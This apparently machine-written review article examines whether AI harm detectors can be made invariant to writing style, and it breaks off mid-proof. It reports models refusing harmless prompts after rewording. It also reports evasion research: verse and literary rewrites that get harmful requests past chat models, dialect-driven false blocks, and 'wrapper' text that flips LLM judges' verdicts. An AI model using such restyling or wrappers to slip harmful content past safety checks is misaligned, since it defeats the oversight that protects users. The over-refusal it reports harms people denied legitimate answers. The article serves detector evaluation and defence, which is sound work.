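# Can harm detection be made invariant to writing style? Evidence from authorship obfuscation and text style transfer

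## The question and the terms it needs

A harm detector is any system that decides whether a text or request is harmful. Companies that run chat models use them to block dangerous requests, and researchers use them to grade how safe those models are. A known weakness is that the verdict can change when someone rewrites the same request in another style.

The same harmless request can be written in different styles. In plain prose, it might be "How do I open a window that has been painted shut?" In a legal letter, it might be "The undersigned requests instruction as to the means of opening a window whose sash is sealed by paint." In verse, it might be "The painter came and sealed my window tight; / what tool will let me breathe the air tonight?" Suppose a detector scores texts from 0 to 1 for how harmful they look and blocks anything above 0.5. If the prose gets 0.04, the letter 0.22 and the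 verse 0.57, the detector blocks only the verse, even though all three make the same request.

Those scores are invented, but real scores follow the same pattern. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a detector score two polite refusals on a scale where 1 means safe. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98. "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, which counts as unsafe, probably because it contains the word "unsafe". The opposite error, in which a harmful request passes as safe because it rhymes, is more dangerous.

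*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines content as what a text conveys and style as how the text conveys it. Style here covers word choice, syntax, tone, register, dialect and format. Restyling means rewriting a text in another style while trying to keep its content. The line between style and content is not sharp. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) splits a document into its ideas and its prose, and counts the organisation of the text among the ideas. By that definition, turning an essay into a bulleted list may change its content.

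A detector is style-invariant if its verdict stays the same whenever only the style changes. One common reason detectors are not style-invariant is that they learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label is about. If most of the harmful examples in a training set are blunt one-line demands, bluntness predicts harm in that set, and a detector can learn to react to it.

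### Four kinds of harm detector

A guard model is a separate model that labels the inputs or outputs of a chat model as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built one. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and replies by hand, and the team trained a small language model on three quarters of them. The guard model receives a written policy with numbered categories of harm, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply. The two need separate verdicts because a harmful question can get a harmless answer. The guard model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the relevant categories. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate. The score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token.

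Probes read the inside of a model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers. These lists are the model's representation of the text, also called its activations, and the model computes everything it writes from them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations. In the simplest version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the score is

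score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j out of n, taken from one layer in the middle of the model. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A text counts as harmful if its score exceeds a threshold. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, with the probe measuring how far along it a text lies.

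Probes are attractive because they use activations the chat model computes anyway, so they add almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the best performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now runs such probes in Gemini. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system, which puts a probe in front of a slower, more accurate second stage. They train the probe on scores averaged over a run of neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one odd token could flag a whole conversation.

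An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade whether a reply is harmful. It is used mostly in evaluations and needs no special training, because the prompt states the criterion. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one Claude model read each reply alongside the original request and judged whether the reply declined and whether it gave usable harmful content. Its judgments about harmful content agreed with those of human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Other evaluations combine several judges. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), which tests 31 models on restyled requests, takes the majority vote of three judges and passes unclear cases to people.

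Finally, a chat model acts as a harm detector whenever it refuses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI used to train its models to classify each prompt as safe and answer in full, or as unsafe and decline. The model gives no harm score, so researchers have to infer its verdict from the reply, usually with an LLM judge. Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 model answering one wording of a request and refusing another that asked for the same information. The refused wording also hinted more openly at bad intent, so style alone may not explain the difference. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded each reply with the product of its safety and helpfulness scores. A model trained this way often gives part of an answer, which makes it harder to classify each reply as either a refusal or an answer.

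### How to read the numbers

The label flip rate is the share of texts for which at least one meaning-preserving rewrite changes the detector's label. If 200 texts have five rewrites each, and 30 of the texts have at least one rewrite that gets the other label, the rate is 15%. The rate rises with the number of rewrites per text. If every rewrite has an independent 2% chance of flipping the label, the same detector has a rate of about 10% with five rewrites and about 33% with twenty. Texts that score near the threshold flip most easily, which is why Pinneri and Louizos report them separately from texts with a confident score. A detector that labels everything harmless has a label flip rate of zero, so the rate means little without an error rate beside it.

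The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. If a model answers 4 of 50 harmful requests in plain prose and 15 of the same 50 in verse, the rate rises from 8% to 30%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate counts the attacks that a judge marked as successful, and that the choice of judge can affect it more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that attacks using rarely written languages had a 96.0% success rate when graded by a search for refusal phrases and 2.7% when graded by an LLM judge.

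According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and both rates measure those quantities accurately. Restyling puts that accuracy in doubt, because a request in verse may well bring a reply in verse, and the judge may then have to handle the new style too. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model retell replies as stories. Human annotators gave the stories the same labels as the originals, but the share of harmful replies that one automatic judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. Such a judge would make an attack that draws out harmful stories look weaker than it is.

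The false block rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector marks as harmful. A detector that blocks 20 of 1,000 harmless requests has a rate of 2%, and at a million harmless requests a day it blocks 20,000. Published figures vary enormously with the harmless texts behind them:

- Anthropic's system flags 0.05% of real traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Some of the flagged traffic must be harmful, so the false block rate is probably lower still.
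- Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, blocked 9% of the harmless cases in a curated test while catching 85% of the violations, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports.
- The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful.

Prompts of that last kind are the ones that matter most for style, because their wording points one way and their content the other.

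AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector's scores rank harmful texts above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in three of the four pairs of one harmful and one harmless text, so the AUROC is 0.75.

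AUROC can miss the effect of style on a detector's scores. If verse lowers every score by 0.2, the ranking among poems and their AUROC don't change, but harmful poems that would otherwise score 0.6 score 0.4, below a threshold of 0.5. This is a practical concern, because *Linear Probes Transfer* also found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

### Two fields that change style and hold content fixed

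Authorship attribution means identifying the author of a text from the text itself, and it has become very effective. Desai and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from the text alone, though the reviews had never been public. Authorship obfuscation defends against attribution by rewriting a text so that its author is harder to identify while its meaning stays the same. *JAMDEC* (2024) formally defines the task with a set of candidate authors, a text by one of them, and an attribution model trained on the writing of all of them. The obfuscator succeeds if the model can no longer identify the right author and the text keeps its meaning.

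The organisers of PAN 2016, a shared contest on authorship and plagiarism, graded obfuscators on three qualities. Obfuscated text was "safe" if analysis could no longer reveal the author, "sound" if it kept the original meaning, and "sensible" if it read like normal text. *The Case for Being Average* (2017) describes a system that did best on safety but lagged on sensibility. A competing system produced sound and sensible text but hid authorship poorly.

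Text style transfer aims more generally to rewrite a text in a chosen style, such as formal or Shakespearean, while keeping its content. Troiano and colleagues write the task as learning p(t′ | s, t), the probability of an output t′ given the input t and the desired style s. Their example of a shift from formal to informal turns "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?", which may not fully preserve the content. *Text Style Transfer* (2024) describes three ways researchers usually score the output: a classifier checks the new style, overlap with the source serves as a proxy for preserved content, and a language model rates the fluency. Overlap is a crude proxy because a change of style has to change words. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) therefore argues that any measure of preserved content must take the intended style shift into account.

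Authorship attribution needs a text's style and can discard its content, while harm detection needs the reverse. A perfect obfuscator would be an ideal first stage for a harm detector, because it would remove the style of each request and keep only what the request asks for. If an attribution model can still identify the author after a rewrite, some style remains, and a harm detector could still react to it. Researchers in authorship obfuscation and text style transfer have spent years measuring how much style remains after rewriting and how much meaning is lost.

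### The argument in five premises

The case for style-invariant detection rests on five claims.

1. A writer or a machine can change the style of a text without changing its content. Style transfer as a field starts from this assumption.
2. Models represent style and content separably. Somewhere in the activations, the information about how a text is written lies apart from the information about what it says, so that an engineer could remove or ignore the one and keep the other.
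3. Harmfulness depends on content alone. Two texts that say the same thing deserve the same label, however they say it.
4. Training or editing can make a verdict ignore style, and the detector can still tell harmful texts from harmless ones afterwards.
5. Invariance learned on known styles holds on new ones. A developer can train on legal prose and sonnets, but users will bring styles that nobody listed. Pinneri and Louizos tested for this by keeping styles such as legalese and pirate talk out of the training data.

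If the first or third claim is false, a perfectly invariant detector would sometimes be wrong. The second and fourth claims concern whether anyone can build such a detector, and the fifth concerns whether it would work outside the laboratory.

Engineers have tried five ways to make harm detection invariant to style, and each relies on these claims differently. One is to rewrite every input in a neutral style before judging it. This needs no theory of how the detector works internally, but it fails if the rewriter drops the harmful part. Another is to add restyled copies of the training examples and give each copy its original's label, which assumes that the content survived the restyling and that the harm lies in the content. A third, consistency training, penalises a model for treating rewrites of the same text differently. It can work without labels, but it also assumes that all the rewrites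 deserve the same verdict.

The remaining two routes work on activations and depend on separability. Concept erasure edits the activations to remove the information that predicts a chosen attribute, here style. The other route leaves style in place and trains a probe to detect harm directly. The training data are often matched pairs, which are texts that differ in only one respect, such as two questions about the same household chemical, only one of which is harmful.

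## How much safety behaviour changes with style

Restyling can get a harmful request past a detector or get a harmless text blocked. Both effects vary a great deal with the style and the detector.

### Missed harm

In the *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, 31 models answered 3.84% of harmful requests in their original wording and 55.75% after a literary rewrite. The rewrites also gave the models a text to analyse, so style was not the only thing that changed.

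Ordinary rewording changes the average attack success rate much less. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 370 harmful requests, each worded five ways: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate was between 8% and 13% for every wording. Comparing each rewording with the original on each model gave 20 comparisons, of which only six showed a reliable difference. In five of those six, the rewording made the model safer.

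Although the average stayed steady, the replies to many individual requests changed with the wording. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other, and changes in the opposite direction roughly cancelled these out. Chance doesn't explain the new failures, because sending the original wording to two of the models five times never turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. A safety test with one wording per request therefore misses many unsafe replies. On average, one wording exposed about 53% of the requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one of the five wordings, and three wordings exposed about 85%.

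The same models also became stricter with some harmless prompts. Of 250 prompts that a well-calibrated model should answer, the models newly refused between 6% and 18% in at least one rewording. These prompts did not match the harmful ones in topic, so the two ranges are only roughly comparable. Still, the results suggest that rewording makes refusals erratic in general, not only weaker.

Pinneri and Louizos found that guard models also change their verdicts when a text is simply paraphrased. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao et al., 2026) shows that fine-tuning a model on a style makes it more vulnerable to attacks in that style.

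### False alarms on dialect

The oldest evidence on false alarms comes from toxicity classifiers, which social media platforms used to find abusive posts before guard models existed. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English correlated with high toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned the correlation and, according to the history in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets.

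Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the data. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five separately labelled sets of tweets and found racial bias in all five. They warned that such classifiers could discriminate against the groups that are often the targets of abuse.

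Classifiers can use dialect as a shortcut for judging toxicity in these datasets, and other communities face the same problem. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it misclassified friendly mock insults as real ones. They also cite a 2021 test in which four classifiers correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but labelled harmless swearing almost perfectly. They attribute this gap to training data that often includes harmless swearing but rarely includes affectionate slurs.

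Newer systems still make these mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, so they blocked too many posts that reclaimed a slur or argued against hate, and they missed hate in coded language. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems, including Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's, and four general chat models on 300 posts containing slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had labelled each post. No system reliably agreed with their labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. These posts test more than style, though, because the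 meaning of a slur depends on who says it.

Kim, Choi and Kim (*Not Safe for All*, 2026) ran a more controlled test on filters that screen requests to image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five other varieties of English, which gave 23,080 new prompts. NSFW-T, a small open classifier from 2022, blocked far more harmless prompts in some dialects. The OpenAI Moderation API blocked almost no harmless prompts in any dialect but caught slightly fewer harmful prompts.

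| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts blocked | NSFW-T: harmful prompts caught | OpenAI Moderation API: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 71.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 76.1% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 74.1% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 69.4% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 73.2% | 25.4% |

African American English raised NSFW-T's scores by about the same amount on harmless prompts (0.14) as on harmful ones (0.13). The filter still separated the two about as well as before, but its scores were higher relative to a fixed threshold. No single threshold corrects such a shift. *How AI Fails* (2025), a small test of an open toxicity classifier, found more false alarms on African American English at every threshold. Chicano English had a worse effect on NSFW-T, raising scores by 0.23 on harmless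 prompts but only 0.05 on harmful ones, which made the filter less able to distinguish them.

NSFW-T reacts to particular features of particular dialects rather than to any unfamiliar text. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the standard prompts until a text-encoding model placed them as far from the originals as the dialect versions. The typos changed NSFW-T's false block rate by less than half a percentage point. The lack of change for Indian English also fits this explanation.

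Chat models can refuse fewer requests when users write in dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to respond to sentence openings from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. Refusals rose when a user stated in standard English that he was Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. Most of these tasks were harmless, so fewer refusals were largely a gain, although the replies on politics and religion were also more negative. The dialect instructions included a plea for help that the plain instruction lacked, which may explain some of the drop.

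Bias can also arise during a chat model's training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score candidate replies at that stage. The reward models' scores matched human preferences about 4% less often on African American English than on mainstream English, and were often higher for the mainstream version of a text.

Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, could tell hateful sentences from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than a native speaker would be. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

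### What attention patterns show about verse

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to find out why a model that refuses a request written in prose will answer it when it is written in verse. They studied attention in Qwen3-14B, an open chat model from Alibaba. For each token a language model writes, attention gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with a higher weight have more influence on what comes next.

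The researchers tested Qwen3-14B on 1,197 harmful prose prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, and on 1,200 verse versions written by another model. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 125 of the prose prompts (10.44%) and 563 of the verse prompts (46.92%). Three LLM judges labelled the answers, and people checked the labels.

For each prompt, the team recorded the attention weights while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of its answer, then reduced them to 72 averages. Each average covers one of three stages of the answer, one of four groups of layers and one of six kinds of prompt token, such as punctuation, figurative language or the words that carry the harmful request. They trained probes on these 72 numbers:

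- A probe for telling verse from prose was right 98.5% of the time.
- A probe for predicting which prose prompts would get an unsafe answer was right 67.3% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71.
- The same kind of probe for verse prompts was right 65.8% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.72.

Guessing would be right a little over half the time on the last two tasks. More flexible classifiers did no better, so the probes' simplicity probably doesn't explain the weak results. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model clearly registers verse, so a failure to notice it is not why verse gets through. However, the model's attention patterns are a poor guide to whether it will refuse.

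The 98.5% is less impressive than it looks, however, because a probe could separate much of the verse from the prose by length alone. The verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens at each step, so the average token in a longer prompt gets less. The probe's own weights fit this explanation. Its strongest signs of prose were high attention to punctuation and to function words such as "the" and "of", which appear in any text and would get a larger share in a shorter one.

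The verse prompts also differed from the prose in vocabulary. The researchers took 30 pairs of prompts and removed poetic features from the verse or added them to the prose. Changing one feature altered the safety label about 16% of the time. Adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 prose refusals into unsafe answers, but the researchers traced all seven changes to explicit words that the rhyme had displaced. Vocabulary was the only feature that consistently made a difference. Some of the 36-point gap between prose and verse may therefore come from missing keywords rather than poetic form.

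The safety probes' weak results are also limited evidence. Every prompt in the set was harmful, so the probes had to predict how the model would behave rather than recognise harmful requests. The 72 averages discard most of the detail in the attention weights and omit everything the model computes outside attention, where harm may be easier to detect. All of these results come from one model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

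### Whether the rewrite kept its content

A rewrite can lose the detail that made a request harmful, just as a harmless question about how to open a painted-shut window might become a poem about stale air. If a detector labels a harmful request and its watered-down rewrite differently, both labels may be right, and counting the change as an error overstates the effect of style. Tests of chat models tend to understate the effect instead. A vague request gets a vague answer, the judge finds nothing harmful in it, and the style looks less dangerous than it would have with a faithful rewrite.

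*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), a test of four moderation classifiers, acknowledges that some of its rewrites may have changed how harmful the text was. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* describes no separate check for this, and its judges had to call a reply unsafe whenever they were uncertain, so the large gap it reports could overstate or understate the effect of style.

*Single Canonical Prompts* used a Claude model to rate whether each rewrite kept the intent of the original. Excluding the rewrites that failed made little difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one wording fell from 27.8% to 25.9%. But a check on intent can miss changes in content, since a rewrite can keep the aim of a request and still drop the quantity or the material that would have made the answer dangerous.

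Kim and colleagues had a second model translate every dialect prompt back into standard English and found negligible differences from the original on two measures of toxicity and one of meaning. Their direct comparison of each prompt with its dialect version is less conclusive. On a similarity scale where 1 is the closest possible match, harmless prompts in Chicano English averaged 0.61, barely above the 0.56 for two different prompts from the same category. The low score may reflect the change of style rather than a loss of content, but it makes the evidence that content survived weakest for the dialect in which NSFW-T had the most false alarms. No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts.

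### Judges that react to tone

Almost every published attack success rate comes from an automated judge (Gao, 2026, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*). Style probably sways these judges too. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a study by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which apologetic wording flipped judges' safety preferences by up to 98%.

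*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without the risk of losing content. The researchers took 600 replies from a public collection of attacks, 300 harmful and 300 refusals, and added a fixed sentence or short passage, called a "wrapper", before or after each one without changing the reply itself. Of the nine wrappers, six made a harmful reply sound responsible and three made a refusal sound dangerous. The flip rate is the share of correctly judged replies whose verdict changed once the wrapper was added. Because a judge can also contradict itself on identical text, the researchers had most of the judges grade the same replies three times and measured how often the verdicts differed.

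These are the flip rates for the two wrappers with the largest effects on harmful replies. One opens with a token refusal, and the other presents the reply as teaching material.

| Judge | Token refusal | Teaching material | Disagreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general grading prompt | 19.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only grading prompt | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
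| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The eighth judge only searched for refusal phrases. Neither of these wrappers affected it, but adding a sentence that promised information before each refusal made it mark as unsafe every one it had previously judged correctly.

Wrapping the text barely changed most of the language models' judgements, and the two models it did affect had different weaknesses. Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are both guard models meant for real use, but no wrapper shifted gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's judgements by more than the model's own noise. Grading the text again does not help much. When harmful replies were wrapped to look like teaching material, Llama Guard 4 passed 11.9% of them as safe in all three separate gradings.

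These wrappers may not count as style, because a refusal or a claim about teaching adds to what the text says. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported separately on wrappers that add only tone, such as a disclaimer or moralising. These flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, both several times the judges' own noise. For the other language models, they flipped at most 0.6%.

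Two people checked a sample of 145 items, though one was a study author and the other saw only 40 of the items. They agreed that the wrappers had left the content intact in every case. They confirmed 90 of 100 flips as errors by the judge, and in the other ten the original label was wrong. The judges were mostly small or mid-sized models, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models.

A wrapper is also a much milder change than retelling a whole reply as a story, which tripled one judge's misses in the study by Eiras and colleagues.

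Judges can disagree widely even on replies that nobody has restyled. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a Claude Haiku model marked most replies in one category unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields, while other judges were more lenient. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, all eight judges agreed on only 55.5% of the unwrapped replies.

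The simplest remedy in that study was a better grading prompt. The two GPT-4o-mini judges were the same model with different prompts. Switching from the longer prompt to a short one, with instructions to ignore tone and look only for usable harmful content, cut the flip rate for the token refusal from 19.9% to 1.7%. It is not clear why this worked so well, because the longer prompt also included an instruction to judge content over tone and a warning about replies that refuse first and then comply.

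## What it means for a detector to be invariant to style

Researchers use "invariant" for several properties, and a detector can have one without the others. Which property is chosen matters in practice, because one of them forces even the best possible detector to make mistakes.

### Counterfactual invariance

The strictest definition comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Take a text and imagine every version of it that differs only in style. A detector f is counterfactually invariant to style if it gives all these versions the same score:

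f(x in style a) = f(x in style b), for every text x and all styles a and b.

The invented detector in the painted-shut window example fails this test even without the verse, because it gives the prose and the legal letter different scores, although both scores lead to the same verdict. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses a looser version in which the scores may differ by up to a small tolerance. Both versions assume that harmfulness depends on content alone.

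Real data usually contain only one version of each text, so researchers have a language model write the others. The model also makes unwanted changes, such as correcting typos. If typos lower a detector's scores, a verse version without typos will score higher than the original, and the difference will look like an effect of verse. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. It would turn the prose into verse, turn that verse back into prose, and compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the remaining difference comes from the verse. This works if the model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and if their effect on the score doesn't depend on the style.

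A judge's verdicts can change even when the wording doesn't, which can inflate the measured effect of rewording. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording the judge's policy flipped 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, but 6.8% flipped with no rewording.

### What invariance looks like without rewrites

Without rewrites, researchers can only compare different texts in different styles. Veitch and colleagues proved that a counterfactually invariant detector produces a statistical pattern in such data, and that the pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

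When the label causes the text, as a film reviewer's opinion causes the review, an invariant detector's scores are independent of style among texts with the same label. Harmful verse and harmful prose get the same distribution of scores, as do harmless verse and harmless prose, so the detector has equal error rates in both styles at any threshold.

By contrast, when shoppers vote on whether a review helped them, the text causes the label. Style and label can still be correlated because something else influences both. Book reviews, for example, might be both more cheerful and more often rated helpful. In that case, an invariant detector's scores are independent of style, so it flags the same share of texts in each style. If style and label are correlated only because of how someone selected the examples, an invariant detector again has equal error rates across styles.

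A harm label can cause the text or result from it. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the direction depends on how people collect the data. The label causes the text when writers state their intent before writing, and the text causes the label when outsiders read it and guess the intent. Meta's testers labelled existing prompts for Llama Guard, so the text came first. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model, the developers started from a written policy of 2,940 subcategories and generated prompts to fit them, so the label came first. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of over 1.19 million examples that mixes human-labelled and generated texts.

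*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2025) proposes another structure for hate speech, in which the writer's true motive and the platform where the post appears determine whether it is hateful, while style affects only how it reads.

Choosing the wrong sign can make a classifier worse. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for departing from one sign or the other. In one experiment, the classifiers predicted the star ratings of product reviews, a task where the label causes the text, after a misleading cue had been planted in the words "the" and "a". With the correct penalty, switching the cue changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the wrong penalty, it changed at least 2.8%, and enforcing that penalty strongly reduced accuracy much more. In another experiment where the label caused the text,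 the wrong penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

Equal flag rates are an especially poor sign of invariance in harm detection. The proof assumes that the content unaffected by style is also statistically independent of style, an assumption Veitch and colleagues name as their main limitation. If verse gets past detectors, people with harmful requests have a reason to use it, so harmful content becomes more common in verse. Even a perfect detector then flags a larger share of verse than of prose.

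Finding the expected statistical pattern doesn't prove invariance either. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) showed that no such pattern limits how often a verdict changes with style. They also showed that if style influences everything a detector reads, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant detectors give the same answer to every text. Style can change every word of a request, so a useful invariant detector has to recover the content, which style doesn't change.

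### Five properties that can come apart

There are five properties that people might mean by invariance to style:

- Invariant verdicts: restyling a text never changes its label. The label flip rate measures how often this fails.
- Invariant scores: restyling a text never changes its score, so the verdict also holds at every threshold.
- Invariant representations: restyling a text never changes its activations, so any detector that reads only those activations has invariant scores.
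- Equal flag rates: the detector flags the same share of texts in each style.
- Equal error rates: the detector misses the same share of harmful texts and blocks the same share of harmless ones in each style.

Checking the first three requires comparing a text with rewrites of it, but flag rates and error rates can be measured on different texts in each style.

An overall label flip rate can be low even when scores change a lot. Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models with paraphrases. In each model, paraphrasing changed the label of fewer than 1% of the texts confidently scored as safe, but 36% to 75% of those confidently scored as unsafe. The overall rate would look low in a mostly harmless dataset.

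The table shows how five invented detectors handle 1,000 prose requests, 20 of them harmful, and 1,000 verse requests, 100 of them harmful. None of the detectors blocks a harmless request.

| Detector | Harmful requests whose verdict changes with style | Flag rate, prose / verse | Harmful requests missed, prose / verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 0% | 2% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| Labels everything safe | 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
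| Misses one topic in any style | 0% | 2% / 5% | 0% / 50% |
| Catches all harm in prose, a fifth in verse | 80% | 2% / 2% | 0% / 80% |
| Catches half the topics in prose, the other half in verse | 100% | 1% / 5% | 50% / 50% |

The detector that misses one topic treats prose and verse identically. Its error rates differ between the two only because, in this example, that topic makes up half of the harmful verse and none of the harmful prose. The detector in the last row has equal error rates, but restyling changes how it classifies every harmful request. Garg and colleagues note that a text classifier can have equal error rates across groups and still fail completely on matched examples, or the reverse.

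Only the detector that labels everything safe passes all three tests. Its verdicts never change, and its flag rates and error rates are equal, but it is useless because it never detects harm. Training for invariance can push a real classifier towards the same behaviour. When Veitch and colleagues made their penalty too strong on a language inference task, the classifier gave every input the same label.

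*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two numbers for an LLM judge. Invariance is the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, and sensitivity is the share that change after an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. At settings chosen for high invariance, the judges averaged 0.945 on invariance but only 0.319 on sensitivity. They missed most of the small edits that mattered, such as removing a hedge.

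Matched pairs of one harmful and one harmless text can test a detector's sensitivity to harm. HaloGuard's developers wrote a harmless counterpart, with the same topic and vocabulary, for every harmful subcategory. The pairs should also cover the styles the detector was trained to ignore. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) found that training a network to ignore certain additions to a graph could also make it respond less to similar additions that did change the answer. Tests with other answer-changing edits did not reveal the problem. By analogy, a detector trained to ignore verse needs to be tested on both harmful and harmless verse.

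### Why equal flag rates force errors

If harm is more common in one style than another, a detector that flags both styles at the same rate must make errors. Equal flag rates may still seem like a natural goal when a filter blocks too many posts in one dialect. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on these errors.

Suppose that 10% of verse requests and 2% of prose requests are harmful, and that a detector flags the same share t of each. Here, the error rate is the share of all texts in a style that get the wrong label, whether harmful or harmless. The proof takes three steps:

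1. In each style, false alarms add to the number of flagged texts and misses subtract from it. The flag rate can therefore differ from the true harm rate by no more than the error rate.
2. It follows that the error rate is at least |10% − t| for verse and at least |t − 2%| for prose.
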